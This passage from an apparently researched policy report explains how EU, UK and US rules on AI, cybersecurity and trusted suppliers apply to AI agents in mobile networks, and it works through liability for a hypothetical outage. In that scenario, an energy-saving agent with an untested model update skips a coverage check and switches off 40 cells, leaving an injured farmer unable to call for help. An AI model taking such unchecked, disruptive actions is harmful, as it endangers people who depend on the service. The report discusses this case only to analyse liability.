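The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

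The provider, usually the company that sells the system, will have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also produce logs and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep the logs. These requirements come closer to what an operator needs to know about an agent than anything in the O-RAN tests. But for critical infrastructure, the act lets the provider assess its own compliance, without an outside laboratory.

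Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppose a vendor installs an energy-saving agent in November 2027 and retrains it every month. The retraining could make it behave very differently even though its architecture and purpose stay the same. It is unclear how much retraining would end the exemption.

An operator can also become a provider without meaning to if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, it might buy a load forecaster meant to advise engineers and connect it directly to the controls that switch cells off.

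The original vendor would then have to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving the operator access for testing. But the European Parliament and Council exempted vendors that have clearly specified that their system must not become a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably put such a clause in their contracts, so an operator should check for one before giving an agent more power.

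### Security duties for suppliers and operators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software sold separately, so it should apply to most commercial xApps and rApps. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, makers will have to ensure that their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, list each product's components, check those from other companies and provide security updates.

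Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The vendor can therefore use the same security evidence for both laws, but it still needs separate evidence of accuracy and human oversight.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This covers a model that an attacker can mislead with false measurements, but probably not one that wrongly forecasts a seaside resort's evening traffic on its own. In that case, the vendor would have no duty under this act to fix the forecast, even though the resulting outage might be just as bad.

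NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, requires operators to manage the risks to their "network and information systems", including risks from their direct suppliers. These systems include electronic communications networks (European Commission, 2023). The senior managers who approve the security measures can be held liable for breaches.

NIS2 also counts accidents that make a service unavailable as incidents. If an agent causes a significant outage, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification, even if the agent's vendor is entirely to blame. If the vendor gets its model from another company, that company isn't the operator's direct supplier, so the operator may have to rely on the vendor to find out what went wrong inside the model.

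### Europe's unfinished supplier rules

EU countries currently decide for themselves which suppliers to keep out of their 5G networks, guided by common recommendations. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give the EU a much larger role. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), the Commission could designate countries as cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers under their control as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public procurement and standards work.

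Mobile operators would have 36 months from the law's entry into force to remove these suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to the legislative tracker BILL. *Joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026), from the operators' associations Connect Europe and GSMA Europe, argues that the supply-chain rules go far beyond what is necessary and would impose unprecedented costs. In the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), governments ask how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and several want lawyers to examine whether the proposal has the right legal basis. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments also want the deadline to depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives.

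By the end of November, EU governments had dropped a proposed power to designate whole countries, according to *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) and *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee will vote in January, followed by the full Parliament, according to *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (MLex, 2026).

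The same proposal would also reform the EU's certification of products, a change that has attracted less opposition. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes certification as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with EU law, and governments generally welcomed that it is voluntary. The Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for a 5G certification scheme in 2021, with NESAS as one of its starting points, but had not adopted one when it proposed the revision five years later. A finished scheme would probably cover network equipment more fully than a third-party agent's decisions, since NESAS tests equipment.

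### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to reduce the risk of "security compromises" and prepare for them. The term includes anything that harms a network's availability, performance or functionality, so it covers an agent's mistakes as well as attacks. Regulations under the act require operators to manage the risks from outside suppliers, write security duties into their contracts and plan for interruptions to a supplier's support.

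The government's 2022 code of practice advises operators to assess how each vendor develops and maintains its products, and to limit and monitor the access of outside companies that administer parts of the network. The code isn't binding in itself, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes it into account when judging compliance and can fine an operator up to 10 percent of its relevant turnover. An agent that changes settings is much like an outside administrator, so an operator could reasonably apply the same limits to both. However, the code wasn't written with such agents in mind and has no test for a model's decisions.

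The act also lets the British government restrict particular vendors on national security grounds. In 2022 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

American rules depend more on a product's origin. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, including telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Operators can't buy listed products with certain federal subsidies, and since early 2023 the FCC has refused to authorise new listed equipment for sale. Authorisation mainly concerns devices that emit radio signals, so an rApp sold as software generally wouldn't need it.

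In May 2025 the FCC extended the approach to the laboratories that test such devices. It voted to stop recognising laboratories owned or controlled by companies on the Covered List, foreign adversaries or certain other entities, with a 10 percent ownership threshold. This makes it harder for a restricted company to influence the test results for its own products. But the tests mostly check radio emissions, so even at a trustworthy laboratory they would not show how an energy-saving agent treats a rural cell.

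### Trusted vendors and open-weight models

Governments exclude suppliers by origin mainly because another state could force a company to spy, send a harmful update or withdraw support. Product tests do little to prevent this, since the harmful update may arrive years after the test. Excluding suppliers by origin does just as little to prevent mistakes, because a company in a friendly country can also train a model on the wrong data.

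The law is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a trusted European vendor builds an rApp on an open-weight language model from a laboratory in a country that the operator's government considers hostile. The operator buys from the vendor and may never deal with the laboratory.

| Rule | A trusted vendor's model behaves badly | A trusted vendor uses a restricted country's open-weight model |
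|---|---|---|
| Bans on listed suppliers (UK, US) | No effect | Probably no effect unless the ban extends to components |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies if an attacker can exploit the flaw | The vendor must check the model as a component |
| NIS2 and the UK's security duties | The operator must manage the risk | The operator should ask the vendor about it |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | The vendor must show that the system is accurate and robust | The vendor needs an agreement with the model's supplier |

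Some of the usual reasons for an origin ban don't apply to downloaded weights. The laboratory can't withdraw a file that the vendor already has or update it remotely. But the weights would still contain any backdoor or data bias from training. It therefore makes more sense to ask what evidence the vendor has about the model than only where the vendor is headquartered.

The AI Act gives the vendor one way to get that evidence. The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies it with a model or component, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a small open-source traffic predictor could be exempt, but an open-weight large language model is not.

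The requirement for an agreement may be difficult to apply, because a vendor can download a language model without contacting its maker, and the maker may not want to sign one. The act's separate rules for general-purpose models also exempt the makers of many open-source models from giving documentation to the companies that build on them. If the vendor can't get an agreement, it may have to choose another model or keep this one out of high-risk uses.

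### An outage with four companies involved

Suppose an EU operator buys an energy-saving agent from vendor A. The agent runs on vendor B's platform and uses a language model that vendor A licenses from vendor C. The operator allows the agent to switch off any cell in one region without approval.

Vendor C releases a new version of its model, and vendor A adopts it after a few quick tests. One evening, the agent reads in a maintenance note that a neighbouring cell "normally" covers a valley. It doesn't check whether that cell is working, as it would have with the old model, and the cell is down for repairs. Using similar reasoning, the agent switches off 40 cells across the region, including the one in the valley. Service is out for three hours, a factory's production line stops, and an injured farmer can't call for help. Vendor B's platform has an option that protects the last working cell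 in an area, but the operator never turned it on.

The operator is responsible to its customers first, since their contracts are with it and not with the three vendors. Ericsson notes that an operator has to pay a penalty when it fails to deliver the service guaranteed to a network slice, so the factory may be entitled to a payment. The operator also has to report the outage under NIS2, and the regulator may ask why the operator let an agent switch off so many cells without protecting the last one.

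Vendor A chose the new model and shipped the update without testing it properly. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, an Ericsson presentation (Teppo, 2024), describes vendors as controlling product development and the choice of component suppliers, and operators as controlling deployment and the choice of vendors. Under that division, vendor A is responsible for the decision to adopt vendor C's new version. Vendor A's contract probably also makes it responsible to the operator for the whole agent, including parts from other companies. If the agent counts as high-risk and the outage happens after December 2027, vendor A may also have broken its AI Act duties on risk management and accuracy.

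Vendor B has the best defence, because its platform worked and offered a protection that would have kept the valley connected. Its defence would be weaker if it had advertised the protection as on by default, or if the protection had failed when the operator tried to use it.

Vendor C's responsibility depends on what it told vendor A about the new version. If it warned that the new version might skip checks, vendor A should have tested for this. If it described the two versions as interchangeable, vendor A may have a claim against it. Such a claim would be much harder to make if the model were open-weight, because open licences usually disclaim liability and vendor A may have paid nothing.

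The operator may not recover much even with a strong claim. Suppose the outage costs it €5 million in penalties, refunds and repairs, and vendor A's contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or €500,000. The operator would still bear at least €4.5 million unless it could recover money from another vendor or get around the limit. It could gain more by negotiating a higher limit before it lets the agent switch off cells than by winning an argument about whose model failed.

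The farmer could instead use new EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product or component without proving negligence. The farmer would still have to show that the failed call caused the harm, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The factory can't use these rules to recover lost production, because they cover harm to people, not companies' business losses.

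Under British law, someone who suffers loss because an operator breached its security duties can also sue the operator, but only with Ofcom's consent. The operator has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. In this example it would need to explain why leaving the last-cell protection off was reasonable.

Fierce Network asked Nokia and Ericsson in September 2026 who would be responsible for an outage caused by AI. Both said it would depend on how the operator had deployed the system, the commercial agreements, the authority given to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. Both also stressed the importance of audit trails that show what the agent did, why and under whose authority.

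That answer describes the law accurately, but it leaves the operator with much of the risk. If the operator also sets the limits on agents, as both companies want, vendors can more easily argue that any action within those limits was the operator's choice. In the example, vendor A could point out that the operator had authorised the agent to switch off each of the 40 cells.

The operator's best reply would be that it authorised vendor A's agent as tested, with the old model. To make that argument, it needs a contract that requires notice and new tests before a model changes, and a record of which version made each decision. If only vendor B holds that record, the operator would have to ask a party to the dispute for the evidence.
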